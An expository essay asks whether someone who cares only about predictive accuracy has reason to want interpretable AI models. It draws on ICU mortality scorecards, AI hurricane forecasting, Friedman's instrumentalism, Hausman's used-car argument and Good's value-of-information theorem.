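# Whether Intelligibility Matters to Someone Who Cares Only About Predictive Accuracy

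## The question and its terms

Predictive systems estimate things that people do not yet know, such as where a hurricane will make landfall or whether a patient will survive. Many of the most accurate ones are black boxes, which means that people can observe and score their outputs but cannot follow their workings. Computer scientists, doctors and philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect, and much of their disagreement concerns fairness, trust and accountability. A narrower question is whether a person who wants only correct predictions has any reason to ask for a system that people can understand.

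This choice arises in intensive care. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, built scorecards that estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. One card fits on a page and uses 15 variables. Age over 80 adds 13 points, metastatic cancer adds 10, and mechanical ventilation adds 9. The doctor sums the points and looks up the corresponding risk, which is 8.6 percent for a total of 46 and 50 percent for a total of 67. The researchers compared their cards with several other methods, including a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that together produce one estimate. The forest performed best, but it had about a million parameters (the yes-or-no splits in its trees), too many for anyone to read through. The scorecards had at most 82, and a doctor can check the card by hand.

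Suppose for now that a hospital's buyer wants only correct predictions, and that the forest is slightly better than the card. Choosing the forest means giving up readability, which this buyer doesn't value for its own sake. Whether the buyer loses anything else depends on what "better" measures. One could object that the gap is too small to matter. Zhu and colleagues regard their cards as on a par with black boxes, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) rejects as a myth the idea that accuracy and interpretability must trade off.

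### How people train and score a predictive system

A learning method starts with past cases whose outcomes are known and adjusts the numbers in a formula until the formula's outputs come close to those outcomes. For the scorecard, these numbers are mostly the points. For the forest, they are the splits, meaning which variable each tree uses and the value at which it divides the patients.

Success on the training cases proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some cases back and score the finished model on those. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, trained a correction for forecasts of cyclone strength on storms from 2016 to 2024 and held back 2025 as a test year (*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*). Zhu and colleagues divided the records of about 30,000 patients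 from one database into five parts, trained on four and scored on the fifth, repeating this until every part had served as the test.

Predictive accuracy is how often, or how closely, a system's predictions match what turns out to be true. The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. For example, if one patient in ten dies, a system that predicts survival for everybody is right 90 percent of the time but useless. So Zhu and colleagues also measured ranking, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The 15-variable card scored 0.836 on this measure, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

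Measuring how well a score ranks patients also leaves out whether its predicted risks are too high or too low. SAPS II, an older score that hospitals still use, had a respectable ranking score of 0.795 in the same comparison but predicted roughly twice as many deaths as occurred. A doctor could use it to tell which of two patients was in more danger, but would be badly misled about how much danger either was in. So someone who cares only about accuracy has already had to choose how to measure it. The invented example later on uses the plain percentage, which is enough to make its point.

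### Black boxes and intelligibility

A model can be a black box without being secret. Google DeepMind released the code and learned parameters of its cyclone model in August 2026, so anyone with the right equipment can run it and trace any of its calculations. Yet Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) treats it as an open research question how the model predicts so accurately from such coarse weather data.

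People can have every calculation in front of them and still not understand the result. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) gives two reasons why this happens with neural networks such as DeepMind's model. There are too many operations for anyone to survey, and a single operation does not stand for anything a person would recognise, such as low blood pressure. The random forest is opaque for the first reason only. It has far too many splits to survey, though each one is easy to read ("is the heart rate above 119?").

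Hurricane forecasters now use both models they can interpret and models they cannot. Traditional models calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere, while the AI models find patterns in past weather. The European centre's physics-based model predicted Hurricane Sandy well, and its American counterpart did not. Forecasters later examined both and found that the European model had represented the storm's spin better, according to Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans—Yet*. They cannot do the same with the AI models. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry calls DeepMind's model the best performer yet but admits that forecasters do not know why such models get a forecast right or wrong.

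Here, intelligibility means what people can know or infer about how a system works or why it gives its outputs. This broad usage follows *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020), which uses the word to cover "interpretability", "explainability" and related terms. It includes different kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others.

The most demanding kind of intelligibility is the ability to follow every step from input to output, as a doctor can with the scorecard. A weaker kind is knowing which inputs matter. A doctor could change only the age in a patient's record and see whether the forest's estimate changes, without reading any of the trees. Researchers have automated this kind of probing. When a separate method explains a black box's output afterwards, the result is called a post hoc explanation. It may be useful, but it is not the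 black box's own calculation.

Another way to understand a system is to know what it is for. The scorecard estimates the risk of death in hospital from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. Someone who knows this also knows not to trust it for a patient in the third week of a stay, and could know the same about the forest. People who call the forest unintelligible usually mean that nobody can follow its steps, but they may still know a good deal about it. Zhou and Danks make a similar three-way distinction, which they tie to the different goals of the people who build, use or live with a system.

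### Three meanings of "accuracy"

"I only care about accuracy" sounds like a complete statement of a preference. It can mean at least three things.

Predictive accuracy can refer to the test score, which is accuracy on cases that developers kept out of training. This is the number developers usually publish, and it is the natural one to compare when choosing between two products. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) defines predictive accuracy through measures of this sort, but adds that an average is often insufficient and that accuracy should also be stable under reasonable changes to the data and the model.

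Predictive accuracy can also mean accuracy on the new cases a system will be used on. These may come from another hospital or a later year and may differ from the test cases in ways nobody has noticed. Zhu and colleagues tested their cards on roughly 100,000 patients from other American hospitals. The 15-variable card had a ranking score of 0.859, slightly above its earlier result.

The researchers also trained some cards only on patients with a particular illness. In the other hospitals, a 40-variable card trained on patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) scored 0.696 on such patients, while a card of the same size trained on all patients scored 0.794. The researchers attribute the lower score to the small number of sepsis patients in the training data. The weaker card was as readable as the stronger one, so readability alone did not ensure accuracy on new cases.

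The third meaning is decision accuracy, which is how often a person makes the right final decision after seeing the system's prediction. People sometimes reject good advice and accept bad advice, so decision accuracy can be well below the system's own accuracy. It can also be higher. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI system was right 86 percent of the time, people without it 55.5 percent, and people who saw its answers 53.9 percent. The last figure was low largely because people stuck to their first judgement when the system disagreed.

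Professionals can also do worse than their best tool, though by much less. In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast at nearly every forecast period, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The centre's forecasters had the model's output that season, but they blend several models and make the final call themselves.

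An invented example shows how the three figures can differ. Two systems, a black box (A) and a scorecard (B), predict whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within a day. Developers train both at one hospital and test them on 100 held-out cases from the same hospital. A predicts 92 correctly and B predicts 90.

A second hospital then tries both systems on 100 of its own patients. A is right on 84 and B on 88. Part of A's success at the first hospital had come from a record-keeping habit that the second does not share.

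Finally, doctors at the second hospital use the predictions to decide which patients to watch more closely. The question has only two answers, so a doctor decides correctly either by following a correct prediction or by overriding a wrong one. Doctors with System A usually follow its predictions. They follow 82 of its 84 correct predictions and override 4 of its 16 wrong ones, so they make 86 correct decisions. Doctors with System B can see how the card reached its total, and they override its predictions more often, sometimes when the predictions are right. They follow 80 of its 88 correct predictions and override 4 of its 12 wrong ones, so they make 84 correct decisions.

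| Correct out of 100 | System A (black box) | System B (scorecard) |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 92 | 90 |
| Accuracy on new cases | 84 | 88 |
| Decision accuracy | 86 | 84 |

A buyer who goes by the test score picks A, one who goes by accuracy on new cases picks B, and one who goes by decision accuracy picks A. Slightly different numbers would reverse the last row. If the readable card had helped doctors catch 8 of its 12 errors instead of 4, decisions with B would have been right 88 times, more often than with A. The example therefore doesn't support either kind of system, and evidence is needed to determine which numbers are realistic.

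The arithmetic behind the last row is general. Let *a* be the system's accuracy on new cases, *f* the share of its correct predictions that people follow, and *c* the share of its wrong predictions that people override. For a yes-or-no question,

decision accuracy = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

If people always follow the system, *f* is 1, *c* is 0, and decision accuracy equals *a*. Otherwise decision accuracy also depends on how people behave, and a drop in *f* or *c* can cancel a gain in *a*. The test score is not in the formula. It matters to the decision maker only as evidence about *a*, and the quality of that evidence depends on how closely the new cases resemble the old ones.

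### Where the question comes from

The person who cares only about accuracy comes from a 2020 paper by Zhou and Danks, which is mainly about the different kinds of intelligibility that different people need. They introduce this person briefly to show that intelligibility has no value apart from people's goals. Their remark is the first of three positions on the question. It holds that a black box can give such a person everything they want, so they have no reason to care whether it is intelligible. The second position is that accuracy itself gives them a reason to look inside, because past success is only a sample of how a system will perform. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a similar view about economic theories in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). The third position is that accuracy is rarely anyone's only goal, so a conclusion about this person settles little about what actual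 doctors, forecasters or patients should ask for. Zhou and Danks can consistently hold the first position and much of the third because only the first is about the imagined person.

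## The case for asking only for accuracy

Zhou and Danks make their argument about the person who wants only accuracy in a single paragraph. Laid out in steps, it is:

1. Intelligibility matters to a person only so far as it helps or hinders that person's goals.
2. This person's only goal is accurate prediction.
3. A black box can meet that goal in full.
4. So this person has no reason to demand an intelligible system.
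5. Wherever intelligibility would lower accuracy, this person has a reason to oppose it.

Step 2 defines whom the argument is about, so pointing out that real doctors also want other things doesn't refute it. Step 1 is a claim about value. Zhou and Danks hold that intelligibility and accuracy alike are valuable only because of what people want to do with a system. Someone who thinks understanding is good in itself will disagree, and no experiment will settle that disagreement.

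The claim that a black box can fully meet the goal is a factual one, and it holds only if intelligibility would add nothing to accuracy, in whichever sense of "accuracy" the buyer has in mind. If a system is right on 84 patients in 100, and looking inside it would let the hospital raise that to 88, the hospital has a reason to look, however accurate the system already is. Step 5 also depends on facts, because it has no practical force unless intelligibility sometimes lowers accuracy. Zhou and Danks say only that it "may well be an impediment".

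Having no reason to demand an intelligible model is different from having a reason to refuse one. If a black box and a scorecard are each right on 90 of 100 new patients, a buyer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either. If the black box is right on 92, the buyer has a reason to refuse the scorecard. Zhou and Danks confuse the two when they write that intelligibility may get in such a person's way and that the person is therefore right not to care about it. Someone who wants only accuracy should care about intelligibility if it makes predictions less accurate.

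The conclusion also needs narrowing, because "intelligibility" is a broad term. Zhou and Danks themselves hold that users must know what a system is for and under what conditions it performs acceptably. They write that trust based only on past performance is fragile, since the user may not know whether a new case falls within the normal range. A buyer who wants only correct predictions needs this knowledge as much as anyone. If the argument works, the only kind of intelligibility this buyer can do without is the ability to follow the steps from input to output.

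Zhou and Danks use this imagined person to show a mistake in what they call the simple argument. It starts from the fact that intelligible models are only some of the models available, so the most accurate intelligible model cannot be more accurate than the most accurate model overall, and will usually be less accurate. Since developers are under constant pressure to improve accuracy, the argument goes, intelligibility is a disposable luxury. Zhou and Danks reject that conclusion because it depends on accuracy being the only goal anyone could have. It may hold for their imagined person, but not for someone who has been identified by a face recognition system and wants to know what in the image led to the match.

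### Judging a theory by its predictions

The most general argument that looking inside a model adds nothing comes from economics. Critics had long complained that economic theory makes plainly false assumptions, such as that firms calculate exactly which price and output will bring the highest return. The economist Milton Friedman answered them in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that the only way to test a theory is to compare its predictions with what happens, and that the predictions that count are those about the phenomena the theory is meant to explain. He did not accept the accuracy of a theory's assumptions as a further test. Philosophers use the term instrumentalism for the view that theories are tools for prediction and should be judged by how well they predict.

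Friedman's first example is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, the distance *s* in feet that an object falls in *t* seconds is

*s* = ½*gt*²,

where *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. The formula gives 64 feet for two seconds. Real objects fall through air, which at sea level presses with about 15 pounds on every square inch. One might ask whether 15 is close enough to zero for the formula to apply, but Friedman thought the question foolish as it stands. For a compact ball dropped from a roof, the formula is very nearly right. For a feather it is wildly wrong, although the air pressure is the same. Only the predictions reveal whether the false assumption matters.

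Friedman then imagines predicting where leaves grow thickest on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, as if it knew the relevant physics and could move at will. Leaves know no physics, but the hypothesis still correctly predicts that they are generally denser on the south side, and less so where something shades that side. An expert billiard player shoots as if working through complicated formulas, and firms behave as if they were solving equations for the highest return. Friedman thinks asking a businessman how he sets his prices is no better a test of the theory than asking the billiard player how he picks his shots.

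The same reasoning applies to a predictive system. A doctor who rejects the random forest because one of its splits looks medically odd is like a critic who rejects the formula because the room contains air. The odd split doesn't count against the forest if it predicts well for new patients, and the doctor can find out whether it does without reading the split.

Friedman, however, was defending simple theories. He thought an important theory explains much by little, and that its assumptions are false because it leaves so much out. A random forest with about a million parameters is far from simple. His test does not depend on a theory's size, so it is fair to extend it to black boxes, but he did not have to consider a theory that nobody could read.

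Friedman's own example also gives his opponents an argument. He insists that a statement of where the formula works is part of the theory, and that people revise this statement as experience accumulates. He adds that physicists developed a more general theory, largely by trying to explain the simple formula's errors, and can use it to calculate some of the effects of air. Anyone who has to predict the fall of an object that nobody has yet dropped would want that theory. Friedman concedes that people must sometimes judge a hypothesis before they can test it properly, and must then rely on indirect evidence. Hausman later attacked the same weakness, replying that past success is only a sample of how a theory will perform.

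### Medicine that works without a theory

Zhou and Danks claim that a person has little reason to demand a change if a black box meets their goals, and they cite the ethicist Alex John London in support. London made the case for medicine in 2019, and Buijsman discusses him as one of the main opponents of requiring explanations from AI systems. London's argument is historical. He thinks that people who demand explanations from medical AI idealise medicine as a field where experts act on well-understood causes.

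The picture fits structural engineering. An engineer knows how materials behave under load, can simulate a bridge before anyone builds it, and can explain each choice to the people who will pay for it. London traces this ideal to Aristotle, who also observed that practitioners with long experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory. A practitioner who knows to prescribe chicken is more useful to a patient than a theorist who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. The best physician has both kinds of knowledge, but where only one is available, Aristotle preferred knowledge of particular facts because it matters more for acting successfully.

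London argues that much of medicine is still in the practitioner's position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. Theories of disease also have a poor record of producing treatments. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there.

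Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that this was false. Another mistaken theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. In both cases patients suffered because doctors acted on a convincing explanation before anyone had tested it well enough.

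London uses this history to criticize those who would give up accuracy for readability. A less accurate diagnostic system misses more disease and sends more healthy people for tests they don't need. He writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless its supporters can show benefits that make up for this harm. Even a small difference in accuracy can lead to many errors. If a hospital makes 10,000 predictions a year with a model that is right 90% of the time, and could have used one that is right 92% of the time, it makes 200 avoidable errors a year.

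London is also wary of readable models even when they are equally accurate, because people who can see which inputs a model uses may take them for causes. He mentions a system that associated a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of returning to hospital. That association may help with prediction, but it doesn't show how to keep patients from coming back. Overconfident users can end up relying on a readable model for decisions it was never suited to. If London is right, readability could make decisions less accurate without changing the predictions.

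The history supports testing over theory more clearly than it supports black boxes over readable models. The surgeons went wrong by trusting an explanation that no trial had checked. Zhu and colleagues tested their mortality card on the same patients as the random forest, so a hospital that chooses the card is not repeating the surgeons' mistake. The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect, because doctors gave the drug and could observe whether the pain eased, whereas a test score measures only how well a system's outputs matched outcomes in past records. London limits his conclusion to fields where people know little about the underlying causes, and he would restrict each system to the tasks on which people have tested it.

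### What makes a black box reliable

If nobody can follow a system's workings, its users need another reason to believe its output. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma hold that the reliability of the process is reason enough, a view they call computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek had developed it for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma extend it to medical AI. In their example, staff are justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right if the system that calculated it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

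This can sound like saying that a good record is sufficient, but the definition asks for more. It compares two processes with the same good record, one reliable and one that has merely been lucky:

P(next results trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy, given an unreliable process that was lucky so far).

The user therefore needs evidence that the record was not luck. Durán and Jongsma adopt four kinds. Developers can check the system's answers against known solutions and experimental data. They can vary the model to learn whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model. They can look at how similar systems have performed in use in the past. They can also ask experts, whose judgement Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine. A system's reliability can also differ between institutions. Durán and Jongsma cite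 IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

Buijsman illustrates how demanding this standard of reliability is with a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The system might do well on a technical test, but it still wouldn't count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is no guide to criminality. On this view, a high test score isn't enough even for someone who wants only true predictions. The example also shows that reliabilism still requires intelligibility in the broad sense, because experts can object to the use of faces only if they know that the system uses them.

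Durán and Jongsma also object to post hoc explanations. Someone who looks at a heat map showing which parts of an image mattered to a black box has to trust that the map matches what the black box did. The program that draws the map may itself be opaque or misleading, so the viewer now has to trust that program too. This is a serious objection, but it does not apply to the mortality scorecard, because the doctor reads the calculation itself. Durán and Jongsma's only objection to simple models like the scorecard is a suspicion that building them might defeat the purpose of using AI.

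They say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, yet later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. They leave the relation between the two for another occasion. If they mean the later remark, they give less support to a buyer who wants only accuracy than their title suggests.

However, they distinguish believing a prediction from knowing what to do about it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will probably develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. More accuracy would narrow their disagreement, but as long as some risk of error remains, they also have to weigh one harm against another.

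### Human experts as black boxes

Patients already take advice from experts whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A doctor who judges how a drug will suit a patient with several illnesses often goes beyond what trials have established. London describes such judgements as coming from a neural network in the doctor's head. It may be unclear what information the doctor used, and an equally qualified colleague might answer differently. When people do explain their decisions, their reasons may be after-the-fact rationalisations. According to the double-standard argument, hospitals that accept all this from people cannot consistently reject a more accurate machine for being opaque. Durán and Jongsma cite a version by Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that medical AI need not be more transparent than human decision-makers and that nobody can effectively inspect human decisions. They add that doctors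 already answer for their use of MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain.

The argument shows only that machines and doctors should be held to the same standard, which could also be done by asking more of doctors. It is most persuasive when a hospital must choose now between an opaque machine and an equally opaque person. It is weaker when the choice is between a forest and a scorecard, because the scorecard is easier to follow than either the forest or a doctor.

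The main reply is that human explanations, however imperfect, serve a purpose. Buijsman says that outside AI, people typically use explanations to work out what to change when a decision process goes wrong. If a doctor misses a diagnosis and explains that the blood results arrived after the decision, the hospital knows to change the order of those steps. A wrong output from a black box doesn't show what to change. Its mistakes are also hard to foresee. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. People have long experience of the mistakes tired or hurried doctors make, but few would have thought to test how driving software responds to the moon.

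London partly answers this. Developers can measure the accuracy of an explicit system and improve it bit by bit, which is much harder to do with a clinician's judgement. Error counts can guide correction even when no one knows why the errors occurred. So for someone who wants only accuracy, the reply succeeds where explanations lead to better corrections than error counts do. The double-standard argument cannot settle how often that happens, which is a question of fact.

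### The hurricane forecasters

Forecasting hurricanes is close to an ideal case for asking only for accuracy. The truth arrives within days, and the US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts and those of its models after every season. It measures a forecast's skill by comparing its error with that of a simple baseline, which for a storm's track uses only past storms and the current storm's motion:

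skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

A skill of 50 percent means that the forecast halved the baseline's error, and a negative skill means that the baseline did better.

The centre first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the centre's 240 official Atlantic forecasts that year misplaced the storm by an average of 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 kilometres) at five days. Google DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, a smaller lead than Local 10 had suggested. The comparison leaves out the season's first two storms, for which the model was not yet available. The gap between DeepMind's model and the main American physics-based model was much wider. *Google's AI weather model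 is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports preliminary calculations by the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy, who found average five-day errors of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for the American one.

The lead over the human forecasters grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by 6 September, DeepMind's model was beating the official five-day track forecasts by as much as 30 percent across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It only matched the centre's forecasts of storm strength. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports DeepMind's finding that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The centre has since added the model to some of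 the blends its forecasters consult.

In October 2026, National Hurricane Center forecasters followed DeepMind's model closely from their first advisory on the storm that became Hurricane Isaias, and predicted a Category 2 hurricane. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* describes their decision. Many physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different track. KJZZ reports that conventional models at first predicted that Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, but it came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 hurricane. The centre's director, Michael Brennan, explained the choice by the AI models' record and their consistency from one run to the next. Neither reason has to do with how the models work. However, the forecasters knew more about the model than its accuracy score, since the centre had helped Google train it and had learned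 about its capabilities in the process.

A failure in the same period also fits the case for judging systems from the outside. The European centre's AI model had predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of strength had essentially negative skill, according to Local 10. Forecasters could see the problem from the scores. The correction that the European centre tested on the storms of 2025 cut the error in strength to about a third. Good scores for tracks had not guaranteed good scores for strength, so forecasters needed to measure each quantity they cared about.

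Forecasters do ask for more than accuracy, starting with consistency. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every few hours, but officials cannot order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Lowry, who writes for Local 10, says the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were lower than the official ones, but its forecasts shifted far more. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that a stable forecast gives people a better basis for planning, and they track how much the official forecast and each model change from one cycle to the next. These forecasters therefore don't care only about accuracy, but consistency is a property of a system's outputs, so anyone can measure it without knowing how the system works.

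Forecasters also want to know why a model gives the answer it does. In the story KJZZ carried, McNoldy says not knowing makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable". For others, the wish to know has more to do with accuracy. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, found DeepMind's model the best of 2025 but harder to use than the physics-based models. Because physics does not constrain it, the model can produce any answer it finds in past data, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust a particular forecast. Forecasters partly get round this by running the model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If the runs agree, they have more confidence in the result.

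That method doesn't require looking inside the model, but the centre does not regard it as a full substitute for doing so. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett lists the constant need to understand why an AI system produced its result among the disadvantages of using one. Researchers are working on the problem, and he expects a more complete answer in a few years, but the centre already uses the models.

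## The case for looking inside even when accuracy is all one wants

Daniel Hausman's *Why Look Under the Hood?* gives a reason to think that knowing how AI models work, as the hurricane forecasters wish to, is useful even to someone who wants only correct forecasts. The essay is about economic theories, but its argument applies to anything people use to make predictions.

Hausman is answering Friedman, but he does not dispute Friedman's goal. For the sake of argument he accepts that a theory has only to predict correctly, and only within its own field. A hospital buyer who wants nothing but correct predictions has the same goal. Hausman then sets out what he takes to be Friedman's implicit argument:

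1. A good hypothesis gives correct and informative predictions about the phenomena that economists want it to explain.
2. The only test of whether a hypothesis is good is whether it gives such predictions.
3. Everything else about the hypothesis, including whether its assumptions are realistic, is irrelevant to judging it.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, although the conclusion does follow from step 2. Hausman shows this with a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably. By the same reasoning, the only test of a used car would be whether it drives that way, and nothing a mechanic found under the hood could matter. Hausman presumes that nobody believes this about cars.

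A road test isn't conclusive, because the buyer cares how the car will drive over the coming years and the test samples only a little of that. A mechanic who finds a worn brake line learns something about next month's driving that the road test did not reveal. Hausman concedes that if buyers could easily check all of a car's future performance, they would have no reason to open the hood, because they would already know everything they cared about. The same is true of a theory whose predictions could all be easily checked. But people need theories for cases where they don't yet know whether the predictions are right, so a complete check is never available when it would be useful.

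This challenges the step in Zhou and Danks's argument that a black box can meet the goal in full. Even if some black box is as accurate as anyone could wish, a buyer cannot tell from a test score whether theirs is, and people have to choose based on what they know. A buyer whose black box turns out to be excellent still had a reason to look inside it beforehand, just as someone whose car turns out to be sound had a reason to call a mechanic. Zhou and Danks are right that someone who knew a system would meet all their goals would have no reason to ask for a different one, but hardly anyone choosing a predictive system knows that.

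Hausman qualifies the argument in three ways. First, a mechanic's report adds less when people already know a great deal about a car's past performance. If a friend's old Mustang has run without trouble for seven years, the report is still worth having after a breakdown or before a new use, but it matters less otherwise. Second, theories do not wear out as cars do, though he thinks a generalisation is as likely to break down as a machine when people don't know the basic laws behind it or the limits within which it holds. Third, a road test is easier to interpret than a statistical study of an economy, so economists have more reason than car buyers to look inside.

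Only some of these qualifications favour looking inside an AI system. Zhu and colleagues' mortality card, which also did well in other hospitals, is something like the friend's reliable Mustang. The point about interpreting tests also favours the black box, because developers can score predictions against known outcomes more easily than economists can test a theory. The point about wear favours inspection. Software doesn't wear out, but hospitals change their equipment, patients and record-keeping, and a system that worked before such changes may fail after them.

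### What a mechanic can and cannot tell

Hausman thinks some faults under the hood don't matter. A broken air conditioner makes no difference to a car in Alaska, and a sensible mechanic can judge which worn parts are likely to cause trouble. A doctor who finds a medically odd split in a random forest has to make the same kind of judgement. An odd split in a single tree may barely affect any prediction, but a strange pattern in most of the trees could affect thousands.

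The economist Herbert Simon (1963), in *Testability and Approximation*, gave a related reason to examine assumptions. Economists derive predictions about matters they cannot observe directly, such as who ends up bearing a tax. They cannot check these predictions against observations, so their confidence has to come from confidence in the assumptions. Simon also proposed that false assumptions are tolerable when real conditions are close enough to the assumed ones for the predictions to be approximately right. Someone who knows that Friedman's formula for falling bodies ignores air resistance can therefore predict that it will fail for a feather.

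*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) applies Hausman's argument to predictive models, using the choice between a decision tree and a polynomial (a formula built from powers of the inputs) as an example. Suppose developers train both on patients aged 20 to 80. For a patient of 100, the polynomial may predict an absurd value, because its powers grow quickly outside the range of the data. The tree will treat the patient like the oldest people it was trained on. A developer who knows this can choose the tree before anyone aged 100 arrives, even though a test on patients under 80 would not have revealed the difference.

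That example requires only general knowledge of how a type of model behaves. Inspecting a particular neural network is harder, and the comparison with cars is weakest here. Mechanics know from long experience which worn parts lead to breakdowns, but it is a factual question whether anyone can foresee a neural network's failures equally well by examining it. Hausman's argument does not settle that question, though it gives the buyer a reason to care about the answer.

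### What an inspection is worth

Relevant information may not be worth having, because it may not change what anyone does. Decision theory offers a way to work out its value. Take a black box (A) and a scorecard (B) again, with new numbers. The buyer knows that B will be right for 88 percent of new patients. A scored 92 percent in testing, but the buyer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training and test data but not in the conditions of use, like the record-keeping habit in the earlier example. If A relies on a shortcut, it will be right for 70 percent of new patients, and otherwise for 92 percent.

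Without an inspection, the buyer should expect A's accuracy to be

0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 92 = 85.4 percent.

That is less than 88, so the buyer picks B. A has the higher test score and is probably the better system, but the possible loss from a shortcut is large enough to outweigh this.

Now suppose an inspector can always tell whether A relies on a shortcut. The buyer will pick B if it does and A if it does not, and can expect an accuracy of

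0.3 × 88 + 0.7 × 92 = 90.8 percent.

The inspection raises accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, or 280 more correct predictions in every 10,000, so it is useful even to someone whose only goal is accuracy.

A fallible inspector is worth much less. Suppose the inspector finds 60 percent of shortcuts and raises a false alarm about 20 percent of the systems that have none. Imagine 100 hospitals in the buyer's position. In 30 of them A relies on a shortcut, and the inspector finds 18 of these and misses 12. In the other 70, the inspector wrongly reports a shortcut in 14 and clears 56. The 32 hospitals that receive a bad report pick B. For the 68 that receive a clean one, the chance of a shortcut has fallen from 30 percent to 17.6 percent, and A's expected accuracy is now 88.12 percent, just enough to prefer it to B. On average, the hospitals get

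0.32 × 88 + 0.68 × 88.12 = 88.08 percent.

The gain over picking B without looking is 0.08 points, or 8 more correct predictions in 10,000. The gain is small because 56 hospitals gain 4 points each by switching to A, while 12 lose 18 points each by trusting a mistaken report.

With these figures, B is the better choice when the chance of a shortcut exceeds about 18 percent. If the inspector found only half the shortcuts, a clean report would still leave the chance at 21 percent. The buyer would then pick B whatever the report contained, so the inspection would not improve accuracy.

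### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that making a free observation before choosing never lowers the expected value of a rational person's choice. It raises the expected value if some possible finding would make the option they'd otherwise have picked no longer the best. For a buyer who cares only about accuracy, an option's value is the percentage of its predictions that are correct.

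Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through Good's proof, which depends on one inequality. For each option *j* and each possible finding *k*, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability of the finding multiplied by the expected value of the option given that finding. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

The left side is the total when the person picks the best option for each finding, and the right side is the total when they have to pick one option for all the findings. With the perfect inspector, A contributes 21 points if it has a shortcut and 64.4 if it doesn't, while B contributes 26.4 and 61.6 in the same two cases. Picking the better system in each case gives 26.4 + 64.4 = 90.8. Picking one system for both gives 85.4 with A or 88 with B.

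Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing a tax system. It could impose the same system on all fifty American states, or give each state whichever system yields the highest income there. The second policy cannot produce a lower total income, because each state earns at least as much under its own best system as under the common one.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the available evidence to one based on only part of it. Both probabilities could be correct relative to their own evidence. Torsell reports that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931, and that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a two-page note he never published.

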